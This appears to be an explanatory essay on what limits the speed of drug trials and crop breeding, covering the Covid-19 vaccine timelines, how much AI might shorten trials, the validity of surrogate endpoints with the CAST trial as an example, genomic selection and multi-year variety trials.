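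A company also has to design and finance phase 3 before it has seen the phase 2 results. That suits a drug with a well-understood mechanism and an early measure of response, but is much less suitable when phase 2 is likely to change researchers' minds about whom to treat.

In September 2026, the US health research agency ARPA-H launched the SURPASS programme to develop "phaseless" trials, with software that predicts results before a trial and analyses them continuously during it. ExecutiveGov's *HHS Unveils SURPASS Program to Modernize Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a companion project, STACK, which will use AI to set up hospitals as trial sites faster and to equip those that have never run a trial. Both are research programmes, so there are no time savings to report yet.

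### The Covid-19 vaccines

The fastest large programme to date produced the first two mRNA vaccines, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

| 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Chinese scientists published the virus's genome; within days Moderna and US government scientists had chosen a vaccine sequence |
| February | Moderna shipped its first vials for testing |
| March | The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on the 16th |
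| April | BioNTech and Pfizer began testing several candidates in Germany |
| May | Moderna started phase 2 |
| June | Moderna settled the dose and design for phase 3 |
| July | Both vaccines entered large efficacy trials on the 27th |
| August to October | About 70,000 people joined the two trials, and most received their second dose |
| November | Both companies reported roughly 95 per cent efficacy; Pfizer applied for US authorisation on the 20th |
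| December | Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on the 2nd; the United States authorised it on the 11th and Moderna's on the 18th |

The companies overlapped nearly every step they could. Moderna injected volunteers while researchers were still testing the vaccine's protection in animals, and it started phase 2 before phase 1 had finished. Pfizer and BioNTech combined their trial phases under a single protocol. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. If the vaccines had failed, much of the money would have been lost, but no patient would have been put through a less thorough efficacy trial.

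The companies developing mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 did not need years of discovery, because scientists had already spent years studying mRNA and the spike protein of related coronaviruses. They also did not have to complete long follow-up before the first authorisation, for which the FDA asked for a median of two months' observation after the last dose. The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval only in August 2021, after longer follow-up.

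Some short waits remained. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart and Moderna's four, and the immune system then needed another week or two to respond. After that, the investigators had to wait for participants to catch the virus.

Follow-up in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial went quickly because infection was common. The final analysis included 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group, from about 35,000 people observed for an average of 46 days each. Unvaccinated people fell ill at a rate of about 7 per cent a year. At a tenth of that rate, collecting the same number of cases would have taken an average of 15 months of follow-up per person.

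Pfizer had counted enough infections to announce its first efficacy result on 9 November, but it could not apply for authorization until about ten days later, when half of its participants had passed the two-month safety mark. Approving the vaccine in two months, as Amodei suggests should arguably have happened, would have required a different standard of evidence. The two doses and the immune response take a month, which would leave one month to make the vaccine, enrol volunteers and count infections, and no time for the safety follow-up.

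### What AI can speed up

Teslo argues that AI won't automatically accelerate trials, partly because of this kind of waiting and partly because of institutions. She accepts that AI can already draft submissions, choose hospitals, match patients to trials and handle data, but expects these uses to help only "at the margins" without deep regulatory reform, because an application drafted faster still waits in the same queue.

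She also describes a loop in which slow trials would delay the AI improvements that might make trials less necessary, because AI systems that predict how drugs behave in people need data from trials in people. Small early trials, where researchers learn how a drug acts in the body, matter most here because they can produce results quickly enough to guide the next design.

The opposing case is that AI could shorten much of a trial. In the 44-month trial above, it could work on everything except the last patient's year of follow-up. Better searches of medical records could find eligible patients sooner, and a protocol with fewer needless entry rules would make more patients eligible. Software could also check data as hospitals enter them, instead of leaving months of queries for the end. If these tools halved the other 32 months, the trial would take 28 months. None of these savings would come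 from a better drug design, and Teslo is most clearly right on that point.

There is little evidence for either side. The FDA reported pilot projects in which AI cut administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. The same article mentions complaints from FDA employees that Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, invented studies, and catching such errors takes time. Drug development as a whole got slower in 2025 despite the spread of AI tools. This is evidence against an immediate effect, but many of the trials behind that figure began years earlier, so it doesn't show what today's tools will do.

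### AI-designed drugs already in trials

A few computationally designed drugs have reached phases 2 and 3. One is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Its phase 2 trial of 71 patients had encouraging results. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 less. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug prolongs life. Insilico reported finding the molecule in about 18 months, but nearly three years passed between the start of phase 1 and the phase 2 results, even though each phase 2 patient took the drug for only 12 weeks.

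Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Schrödinger and Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with both physics-based simulation and machine learning, so it is debatable whether it counts as an AI drug. Takeda, which bought the drug, started phase 3 trials in late 2023 and announced in December 2025 that it had met its main goals, measured after 16 weeks of treatment.

There is also early evidence that AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies have higher success rates (IQVIA, 2026). However, firms decide for themselves which programmes to call AI-enabled, and they may choose easier targets for them. Even if AI does raise success rates, this would bring more drugs to market without shortening any one trial.

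Better design tools can do little for a drug already in trials, because the trials test that particular molecule. A company that changes the molecule, even slightly, generally has to return to animal tests and phase 1. A drug that starts a typical 44-month phase 3 at the end of 2026 and then spends a year under review will reach patients in the second half of 2031, though its chemistry was settled years ago. AI could still help to recruit its patients or analyse its data, but a new molecule, even an ideal one, would have to start with animal tests.

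### The shortest plausible programme

The table estimates the months still needed for two drugs, assuming that AI has already supplied a good molecule, that it works at the first attempt, and that money is no obstacle. One drug treats an acute infection whose outcome is clear within a month, and the other prevents heart attacks and takes two years to show its full effect.

| Step | Acute infection | Heart disease |
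|---|---|---|
| Making the drug and first animal tests | 3 | 3 |
| Permission for human trials | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Choosing a dose in patients | Part of the main trial | 9 |
| Enrolment in the main trial | 3 | 6 |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 1 | 24 |
| Final checks and analysis | 0.5 | 1 |
| Regulatory review | 1 | 2 |
| **Total in months** | **11.5** | **49** |

The estimates assume that there are no gaps between phases and that longer animal studies run alongside the early trials, with the animals always dosed for longer than the patients. The review times match the FDA's fastest current decisions. The total for the acute drug is close to the time the Covid-19 vaccines took from genome sequence to authorisation, so it is demanding but plausible, at least for a common disease. For a rare infection, enrolment alone could take longer than all the other steps combined.

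Developing the heart drug in four years would still be much faster than current practice, since the time from phase 1 onwards would fall from ten years to 45 months. But it would require about 21,000 patients if the drug has a hazard ratio of 0.8 and 1.8 per cent of patients have a heart attack each year. With 10,000 patients, the main trial would take nearly five years and the whole programme about six and a half.

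In the 49-month version, enrolling everyone in the main trial on the first day would save six months. Getting a reliable reading after six months instead of two years would save eighteen months.

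## Surrogate endpoints and other early readings of a result

Investigators can often get an earlier reading by measuring something that changes before the outcome does. A blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure within weeks, while the strokes and heart attacks it prevents would have occurred over many years. Investigators who judge the drug by blood pressure instead of by strokes and heart attacks are using blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint.

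A surrogate endpoint can save the most time in trials where patients live longest. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials that measured survival. The first, in men whose cancer had spread, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in total. The second, in men with localised cancer, followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in total. A surrogate that investigators could read after one year would have shortened follow-up by about eight years in the second trial and by less than a month in the first.

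### What must hold for the swap to be sound

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). If a treatment has no effect on the outcome, a test based on the surrogate should find no effect either, apart from the usual rate of false positives. Later authors, including those of *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials*, break his standard down into four criteria:

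1. The treatment changes the outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate, so that patients with different readings face different risks.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, those who had the treatment and those who did not face the same risk.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding. It requires that λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*), where λ is the hazard at time *t*, *S* is the surrogate's history up to then and *Z* is the treatment group. Once *S* is known, *Z* adds nothing to the prediction, so the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate.

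A made-up example shows why correlation is not enough. Suppose 10 per cent of people with a high reading on some blood test have a heart attack each year, compared with 2 per cent of those with a normal reading. Without treatment, 80 per cent of patients have a high reading. A new drug cuts that share to 30 per cent.

| Case | Yearly risk with a high reading | Yearly risk with a normal reading | Yearly risk for the whole group |
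|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Drug works entirely through the marker | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Marker is only a sign of the disease, which the drug leaves alone | 10% | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| Drug works through the marker but adds 5 points of risk by another route | 15% | 7% | 9.4% |

In all three cases, the drug has the same large effect on the blood test, and people with normal readings do better than people with high ones. But the drug nearly halves heart attacks in the first case, has no effect on them in the second and causes more of them in the third. Only the first case meets the fourth criterion, because in the other two a treated patient with a normal reading is at higher risk than an untreated patient with the same reading.

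Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, may be useless as a surrogate endpoint. Its level rises with the extent of prostate cancer, but Budish and colleagues note that PSA is not part of the mechanism by which the cancer progresses, so researchers cannot assume that a drug that lowers PSA extends life.

Investigators can check the fourth criterion only in a trial that has measured both the surrogate and the outcome, so the first such trial must last long enough to measure the outcome. A marker that passes for one treatment can fail for another. Even a pass can mislead if a third factor, such as the patient's general health, influences both the marker and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this problem. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*,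 a set of reporting guidelines, therefore describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

Statisticians now also compare whole trials. Each finished trial supplies one point on a graph, with the drug's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on survival along the other. If the points lie close to a line, statisticians can use it to predict the next drug's survival benefit from its effect on the surrogate. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually do well in comparisons of patients, but less often in comparisons of trials.

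*Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* applies this method to advanced prostate cancer. The surrogate is the time until a scan shows the cancer progressing or the patient dies. Across 11 trials with 9,927 patients, a treatment's effect on the surrogate explained an estimated 69 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 87). A simpler regression on the same trials implies that a drug that halves the rate of progression lowers the death rate by about 24 per cent. Researchers therefore needed survival trials with nearly 10,000 patients before they could place even moderate trust in a quicker measure, and that trust applies only to advanced prostate cancer.

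### Heart rhythm and blood pressure

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect these drugs to prevent deaths.

CAST tested that expectation. According to Veeva's copy of the trial record, 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400 patients. Before randomisation, patients openly took the drugs so that the investigators could identify those who responded. Only responders then received either a drug or a placebo, without knowing which. In April 1989, the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying.

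After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent) (NEJM Journal Watch (1991)). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Because of how the patients had been selected, a failure to suppress the extra beats could not explain the result. The investigators continued to test the third drug, moricizine, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this part of the study also ended early, with more deaths on the drug.

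Less than two years passed between the first enrolment and the decision to stop. Doctors who relied on the surrogate had therefore avoided a fairly short wait, but had given patients drugs that more than doubled their risk of death.

Blood pressure has been a much better surrogate. The federally funded Framingham Heart Study followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades and identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials helped show that lowering them prevents illness. Budish and colleagues report that regulators then approved almost all beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors and statins, three large families of heart drugs, on evidence that they lowered blood pressure or LDL cholesterol. Age-adjusted deaths from heart disease in the United States have halved since 1968, partly because of these drugs and partly because people changed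 their habits.

The companies that made these drugs avoided a long wait because researchers had already followed the people of Framingham and the patients in the early trials for years. Few other surrogates have as much evidence behind them. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* accepts blood pressure as a surrogate but reports considerable doubts about bone density and glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, lowered blood sugar in a well-conducted trial, but the European Union later withdrew it from the market.

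### Accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or never takes place. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often how much tumours shrink or how long they remain stable.

Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer approvals of this kind from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63 per cent to regular approval, 22 per cent had left the market, and 15 per cent still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024). Only 43 per cent had demonstrated a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. That is about 20 approvals, compared with about 29 conversions, so the FDA must have converted at least nine without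 proof that patients lived longer or better.

The 43 per cent is hard to interpret as a success rate for surrogates. Some of the other drugs may help patients in ways their trials were too small or too short to detect. But OncLive reports that the researchers had to use other published data where confirmatory trials were still running, which may have made the benefit look more common than it is. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) adds that many confirmatory trials themselves rely on surrogates. In those cases, a company has confirmed one early reading with another without waiting for the outcome itself.

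Accelerated approval lets patients have a drug sooner, but doctors still have to wait to learn whether it works. The time the FDA took to convert an accelerated approval to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the study period, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The time to withdraw drugs without a proven benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, and Congress has since made it easier for the FDA to remove a drug when a company doesn't meet its commitments (Medical Xpress, 2024).

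### How long trials steer cancer research

Long follow-up also affects which drugs companies try to develop. To measure this, Budish and colleagues divided cancers by organ and stage into 201 groups, such as localised breast cancer or metastatic lung cancer. They used each group's five-year survival rate, taken from US cancer registries, to indicate how long a trial would need to last. They then used a National Cancer Institute registry to count the trials open to patients in each group between 1973 and 2011.

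Metastatic cancers, with a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localised cancers, with a rate of about 70 per cent, had just over 6,000, and there were fewer than 500 cancer prevention trials. Across the 201 groups, each additional 10 percentage points of survival was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost changed this result little.

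There were 13 per cent fewer privately funded trials for every 10-point increase in survival, compared with 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded ones, so greater need or easier science may not fully explain where companies ran trials. Budish and colleagues offer two other reasons, impatient investors and patents, but cannot tell which matters more. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for it soon after they discover a drug. An 18-year trial would therefore use up most of the patent's term, although the law can restore up to five years. Among trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor, almost all had public funding.

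Blood cancers provided a natural comparison because doctors can count leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow, and the FDA has long accepted such measures. It based its approval on surrogates for 92 per cent of the blood cancer drugs in the sample, against 53 per cent of drugs for other cancers. Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved even for the slower blood cancers, while in other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

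From this difference, Budish and colleagues estimated that if trials in other cancers had been as short, five-year survival in those cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about one more year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the loss came to 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, and they call the estimate "rough at best".

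The comparison's weak point is its assumption that blood cancers differ from other cancers only in their surrogates. Budish and colleagues tested this on the deadliest cancers, where survival trials are short anyway, and found similar numbers of trials for blood cancers and other cancers. That rules out a general scientific advantage for blood cancers, but slow blood cancers could still have been easier to treat than other slow cancers. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size seems much less certain.

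Some cancer specialists also think that surrogates are overused in this field. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12 per cent of the blood cancer trials it examined used survival as their main measure, compared with 35 per cent for solid tumours. The paper acknowledges that patients' long survival may explain this choice but questions whether it justifies it.

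### Drugs against ageing

The longest waits are in trials of drugs against ageing, which could last decades. Researchers can shorten them somewhat by counting several diseases at once. The designers of TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, chose to count heart disease, heart failure, stroke, most cancers, dementia and death. They estimated that they would still need 3,000 people for five years to detect a 20 per cent reduction, according to *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*.

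In *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, Cummings and Kritchevsky (2022) expect that biomarkers could make such trials much smaller and shorter if researchers validate the biomarkers first. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age, risk of death or pace of ageing from chemical tags on DNA. Researchers build them by training a statistical model on samples from many people.

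A clock that predicted age perfectly would give every sixty-year-old a reading of sixty, including those who will die next year, so a clock that predicts death is more useful. *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging* found that an epigenetic measure of the pace of ageing predicted death best of fourteen candidates in BASE-II, a study of ageing in Berlin. This meets Prentice's third criterion, but it doesn't show that a drug that slows the clock also postpones death, just as the fact that extra heartbeats predicted death didn't show that suppressing them would save lives.

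*Is Aging a Failure to Resolve?* requires evidence that a marker responds to treatment and that the change predicts benefit rather than harm before the marker can serve as a surrogate endpoint. For example, a drug might improve an inflammation score by weakening the immune system, leaving people more likely to die of infections. The markers also give inconsistent results. Eating less changes some of the DNA measures but not others, so a trial's result could depend on which measure the investigators chose.

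Researchers can get this evidence by starting a trial now, measuring the markers early and waiting for people to fall ill or die. It is quicker to use frozen blood from old trials whose outcomes are already known. Researchers can run a new test on samples taken before and during treatment, and see whether the change in the marker would have predicted the difference in deaths between the groups. But they can't validate a marker using treatments that don't work, so they need trials that stored suitable blood and tested a treatment that delayed several diseases of ageing. No trial has yet rigorously confirmed that targeting the ageing process can do this in people.

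AI-derived biomarkers do not appear to have passed such a test by 2026. There is no consensus on how to validate these markers before doctors use them, according to *BIOMARKERS OF AGING* (Moqri, 2025), a report on a research consortium set up to address the problem. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* describes epigenetic clocks and protein signatures as not fully validated for regulatory decisions. Machine learning is the usual way to find such patterns in DNA and protein data, so these assessments apply to much of what AI has contributed so far.

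Better AI could propose many more candidate surrogate endpoints and perhaps explain why some of them should work. Once a successful trial has finished and its participants' blood samples are stored, researchers could test thousands of candidates against the deaths recorded in that trial within weeks. Some would fit by chance, so researchers would need samples from a second successful trial to find out which are reliable.

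## Plant generations and growing seasons in crop breeding

Wheat breeders have to wait for plants to grow and for different kinds of weather to test them in. With traditional methods, a new spring wheat takes about seven years to reach the market and a new winter wheat about twelve, according to *Practical application of genomic selection in a doubled-haploid winter wheat breeding program*. *Genomic interventions for sustainable agriculture* gives 10 to 15 years for crops in general. Breeders can now grow successive generations much faster. Testing is harder to speed up, because a variety has to do well in both wet and dry years, and a region gets only one year's weather at a time.

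### A wheat programme year by year

The twelve years of a winter wheat programme might go like this.

| Year | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cross two parent varieties |
| 2–6 | Let the offspring pollinate themselves for five generations |
| 7 | Grow each line in its own small plot and discard the worst by eye |
| 8 | Compare the best lines' yields at several sites |
| 9–11 | Official trials, with seed multiplication alongside |
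| 12 | First sales to farmers |

Breeders need the five generations of self-pollination to produce a line that breeds true, so that farmers' seed grows into the same kind of plant every year. The first offspring of the cross carry two versions of every gene that differs between the parents. Each round of self-pollination halves the share of those genes that still have two versions. After five rounds the share is 1/32, or about 3 per cent, and breeders call the line fixed.

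Breeders then reject most of the lines. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* (Yan, 2021) describes a programme in Ottawa for oats, which also self-pollinate. Each year the breeders sow about 10,000 new lines and select 1,000 by eye. They grow these in larger plots the following year and keep about 200, which they test at several sites for four or five more years to find the best few. The lines that become varieties usually rank at the top by the fifth of these seven years. The last two years mainly confirm the result and supply data for registration.

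Breeders start new crosses while earlier ones are still in development. *ADAM-Plant*, a paper on software for simulating breeding programmes, represents wheat breeding as overlapping cycles, with a new one starting at each step. A firm can therefore release a variety every year even though each one takes twelve years to develop.

Breeders need several seasons to multiply the seed of a new variety. If a hectare needs 160 kilograms of seed and yields 8 tonnes, the stock grows fiftyfold each season. Starting with about 40 grams from a single plant, a breeder has 2 kilograms after one season, 100 kilograms after two, 5 tonnes after three and 250 tonnes after four, enough to sow about 1,560 hectares. Thinner sowing produces more seed for each seed sown, but uses more land. Breeders can multiply seed while the trials are still running, which adds no time but wastes the effort if the variety fails.

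### Faster generations

In speed breeding, plants grow indoors under about 22 hours of light a day and at a controlled temperature, so that they flower early. *Next-Generation Breeding Strategies for Climate-Ready Crops* reports that the protocols Watson and colleagues published in 2018 allow up to six generations a year in wheat, barley, peas and chickpeas, and four in oilseed rape. *Role of Genetics, Genomics, and Breeding Approaches to Combat Stripe Rust* specifies that the wheat figure applies to spring and durum wheat. Winter wheat is slower because it needs weeks of cold before it will flower.

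Speed breeding speeds up a whole programme by much less than sixfold. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes a cycle of eight generations, each taking a year. Speed breeding fits the first four into one year but leaves the other four unchanged, so the cycle falls from eight years to five. That is 1.6 times as fast, which matches Amdahl's formula for speeding up half the work fourfold. Even if the first four generations took no time, the cycle would be only twice as fast. In *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance*, another simulation, a wheat cycle falls from twelve years to seven.

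Breeders can avoid the repeated self-pollination by making doubled haploids. Technicians produce a plant with one set of chromosomes instead of the usual two, for example by growing it from immature pollen. They then treat it with a chemical that doubles the chromosomes. Both copies of every gene are then identical, so the line is fixed after one generation. The method needs a specialised laboratory, unlike speed breeding, which needs little more than lights and a glasshouse.

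Gene editing saves time when breeders want to put one known gene into a variety that is already good. The older way is to cross the variety with a plant that carries the gene, then repeatedly cross the offspring back to the variety. Each backcross halves the share of unwanted DNA, and six of them bring it below 1 per cent. Researchers can instead edit the gene directly in the good variety, but they usually edit cells and then have to regrow whole plants from them, which is difficult in many species. Seed World's *CRISPR-Combo Speeds Gene-Edited Crop Regeneration* (2026) calls this step a major bottleneck and reports an improvement in potato, citrus, strawberry and poplar. Editing helps less with yield, which depends on many genes, most with small and poorly known effects.

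### The breeder's equation

Crossing the best lines of one round produces the next, so a breeding programme improves its plants a little each time. The time from one round of parents to the next is the generation interval. Its effect appears in the breeder's equation, which *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* and many textbooks give in slightly different forms:

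*R* = *i r s* / *L*

Here *R* is the average genetic improvement per year. The selection intensity, *i*, measures how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate, in standard deviations. The accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the breeder's estimate of a plant's genetic value and its true value. The genetic spread, *s*, is the standard deviation of the true values, and *L* is the generation interval in years.

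Suppose a breeder keeps the best 10 per cent of candidates, so that *i* is about 1.75, in a population where *s* is 5 per cent of yield. If she picks parents from field trials every four years with an accuracy of 0.7, yield improves by about 1.5 per cent a year. If she picks parents every year with an accuracy of only 0.4, yield improves by 3.5 per cent a year, about 2.3 times as fast.

Genomic selection makes that choice possible. Breeders measure the yield of many lines in the field and read each line's DNA at thousands of positions. A statistical model uses these data to estimate how much each DNA variant raises or lowers yield. Breeders can then score a seedling from its DNA without waiting for it to grow. The score is in effect a surrogate endpoint for yield, and breeders check it as they would other surrogates, against outcomes already observed.

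*Strategies of preserving genetic diversity while maximizing genetic response*, a simulation of pulse breeding, shows how much choosing parents earlier can shorten the generation interval. The interval is 8.5 years when breeders choose parents in the second stage of yield trials. It falls to five years if they choose parents as soon as the lines are fixed, or 2.5 years if the lines are fixed in a glasshouse. Choosing parents from the second generation after the cross shortens it to one year, and choosing them from the first generation shortens it to six months.

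The best measured evidence comes from dairy cattle. The same paper reports that after breeders adopted genomic selection, the generation interval fell from about seven years to less than 2.5 for the fathers of bulls, and from about four years to nearly 2.5 for the mothers of bulls. Genetic gain per year rose by 50 to 100 per cent. Forecasts for crops are often higher. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain* estimates up to a sevenfold gain for intermediate wheatgrass, a perennial relative of wheat, with the generation interval halved. Halving the interval would only double the gain per year, so most of that estimate depends on the predictions being far more accurate than selection in the field.

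Accuracy is also hard to maintain, because each round of crossing reshuffles the DNA and the new plants resemble the training lines less. If accuracy started at 0.4 and fell by 30 per cent each year, four yearly rounds would give about 1.4 times the gain of one four-year round, instead of 2.3 times. Breeders can restore accuracy by growing some of the new lines in the field and retraining the model, but that takes a season. Fast selection can also use up genetic variation if breeders keep choosing closely related parents.

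Many programmes have long breeding intervals for reasons unrelated to biology. In Bangladesh, breeding raised rice yields by only 0.28 per cent a year in the winter season and 0.18 per cent in the monsoon season, according to *50 years of rice breeding in Bangladesh*, partly because breeders kept using the same popular old varieties as parents. The programme now grows two or three generations a year instead of one and picks parents after one or two stages of trials. It expects gains of 1.5 to 2 per cent a year but has not yet demonstrated them.

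### Why one good harvest is not enough

Genomic selection can give breeders new parents every year, but a farmer wants to know how one particular line will yield over the coming decade. Breeders estimate this from its average in trials. Yan gives the variance among the lines' averages as

V(G) + V(GL)/*l* + V(GY)/*y* + V(GLY)/(*l* × *y*) + V(E)/(*l* × *y* × *n*)

for a trial at *l* sites over *y* years, with *n* plots of each line at each site. V(G) is the variance of the true genetic differences, which the breeder wants to see, and the other terms are noise. V(GL) arises because some lines do relatively well at certain sites every year. V(GY) arises because some do relatively well across the whole region in certain years, as an early-ripening wheat might when the summer is dry. V(GLY) covers effects peculiar to one site in one year, such as a local hailstorm that flattens the tall lines,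 and V(E) covers differences between plots in the same field.

The formula leaves out good weather that raises every line's yield equally. This matters because environment accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in yield in German wheat trials and variety for only 9 per cent, according to *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016).

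More sites reduce every noise term except V(GY)/*y*. If a breeder could plant at a million sites in one year, the other terms would almost vanish, but all of V(GY) would remain. More plots at the same sites reduce only the last term, so *Field Phenotyping Strategies and Breeding for Adaptation of Rice to Drought* recommends adding sites before adding plots.

The winter rice trials in Bangladesh show how much testing at more sites can improve the accuracy of selection. Heritability is the share of the total variance that is genetic, and when breeders select on trial results alone, its square root is the accuracy *r*. With the Bangladeshi variances, the formula gives a heritability of 0.22 for one site in one year. Testing for three years at that site raises it to 0.41, while testing at ten sites for one year raises it to 0.67 and takes two years less.

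Oats in Quebec are different. The table compares the two crops, assuming breeders have unlimited sites. The last column gives the years needed for a heritability of 0.75, which Yan considers adequate. This number is 3 × V(GY)/V(G), with a minimum of one year.

| Trials | Heritability after one year | After three years | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter rice, Bangladesh | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1 |
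| Oats, Quebec, 2013–2015 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Oats, Quebec, 2016–2018 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 6.3 |

The rice trials included varieties released over fifty years, so the comparison between crops is rough. For oats, the candidate lines became more alike and the year effects grew between the first period and the second, so breeders needed five times as many years to tell the lines apart. Yan's average over six overlapping periods is 3.2 years, and Quebec officially requires three.

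Breeders can also misjudge how reliable a single year's results are. With only one season's data, they cannot separate a line that is better across years from one that suited that season, so the genotype-by-year variance, V(GY), gets counted as part of the genetic variance, V(G), and the heritability estimate is too high. The number of sites required also changes from year to year. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* calculates that trials in Ontario needed 9.4 sites in 2017 and 2.6 in 2018.

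Choosing parents requires less certainty than choosing a variety, because one bad parent among ten does little harm. Yan cites a suggestion by Cobb and colleagues that a heritability of 0.5 is enough. By the same formula, reaching 0.5 takes a third as many years as reaching 0.75. On the Quebec figures, a breeder with plenty of sites could therefore pick parents after little more than one year.

### Can anything stand in for more years?

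Breeders could choose sites far enough apart to have different weather. In a wet year, a dry site would give them some evidence of how a line will cope with drought. But the sites also have to resemble the region where farmers will grow the crop, which limits how far away they can be. Yan divides Quebec's oat sites into two groups and finds that yields in the two are only moderately correlated, at 0.65. There was no correlation between the northern and southern oat regions of eastern Canada, so a northern trial doesn't help breeders choose lines for the south, however different its weather.

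Indoors, breeders can create drought or frost at any time and infect plants deliberately. Barley breeders have combined such infection tests with speed breeding to select for resistance to leaf rust and two blotch diseases. Indoor testing works well for a single trait with a known cause.

Yield is harder, though perhaps not impossible. A company with enough money could recreate the weather of ten past seasons in ten sets of growth chambers at once. If it grew 100 candidates in two plots each per season, with plots of 11.6 square metres, the usual size in German trials, it would need about 2.3 hectares of chambers. Each run would take a full growing season, but it would show how the candidates yield in ten seasons' weather. Before relying on the results, someone would have to show that lines rank in the same order in the chambers as in fields with real soil, wind and pests. The field trials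 for that comparison would take several years.

Breeders can run a crop model over forty years of weather records in minutes. The model calculates a crop's growth day by day from the weather, the soil and a few numbers that describe the variety, such as how much warmth it needs before flowering. For a new line, however, breeders first have to measure those numbers, and the model leaves out anything its builders did not include, such as a new strain of rust. It may be more useful for judging how unusual the trial seasons were. If all three trial seasons were wet, breeders know they have learned little about drought.

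Data from old trials may be the best substitute for testing a new line over many seasons. A new line is mostly a new combination of DNA that breeders have already grown in other lines in earlier years. A genomic model trained on twenty years of trials therefore contains some information about how the new line would have done in those years. Yan points out that a method accurate enough to identify the best line would make all later testing unnecessary. That would take an accuracy close to 1, far above 0.4. A moderately good prediction can still spare breeders a year or two of visual selection and keep poor lines out of the expensive trials.

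### Official trials, modified genes and trees

Most countries in Europe do not let a company sell seed of a major crop until the variety has passed official tests. In Germany, more than 100 winter wheat candidates enter these tests each year. They spend three years in trials at up to 30 sites, and 15 to 20 per cent are approved. The federal states then usually test an approved variety for two more years before recommending it to farmers.

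British trials of a variety's value to growers normally last at least two years, according to the Animal and Plant Health Agency's *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops* (2015). Officials also check that the variety is distinct from existing ones, uniform, and stable across generations, which usually takes two growing cycles, or up to four years for grasses (*DUS protocols for testing plant varieties*). Companies may then sell the seed, but AHDB, which British farmers fund through a levy, runs further trials to decide which varieties to recommend. It had 31 fungicide-treated winter wheat trials in the ground for the 2025 harvest, including one with 50 varieties in 150 plots that AHDB describes in *Recommended Lists (RL) winter wheat goes on trial*.

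A legislature could shorten these periods, perhaps with little loss, since the Ottawa breeders usually know which varieties are best two years before the end. But where year effects are as large as in Quebec, a one-year test would approve many varieties that had only suited that year's conditions.

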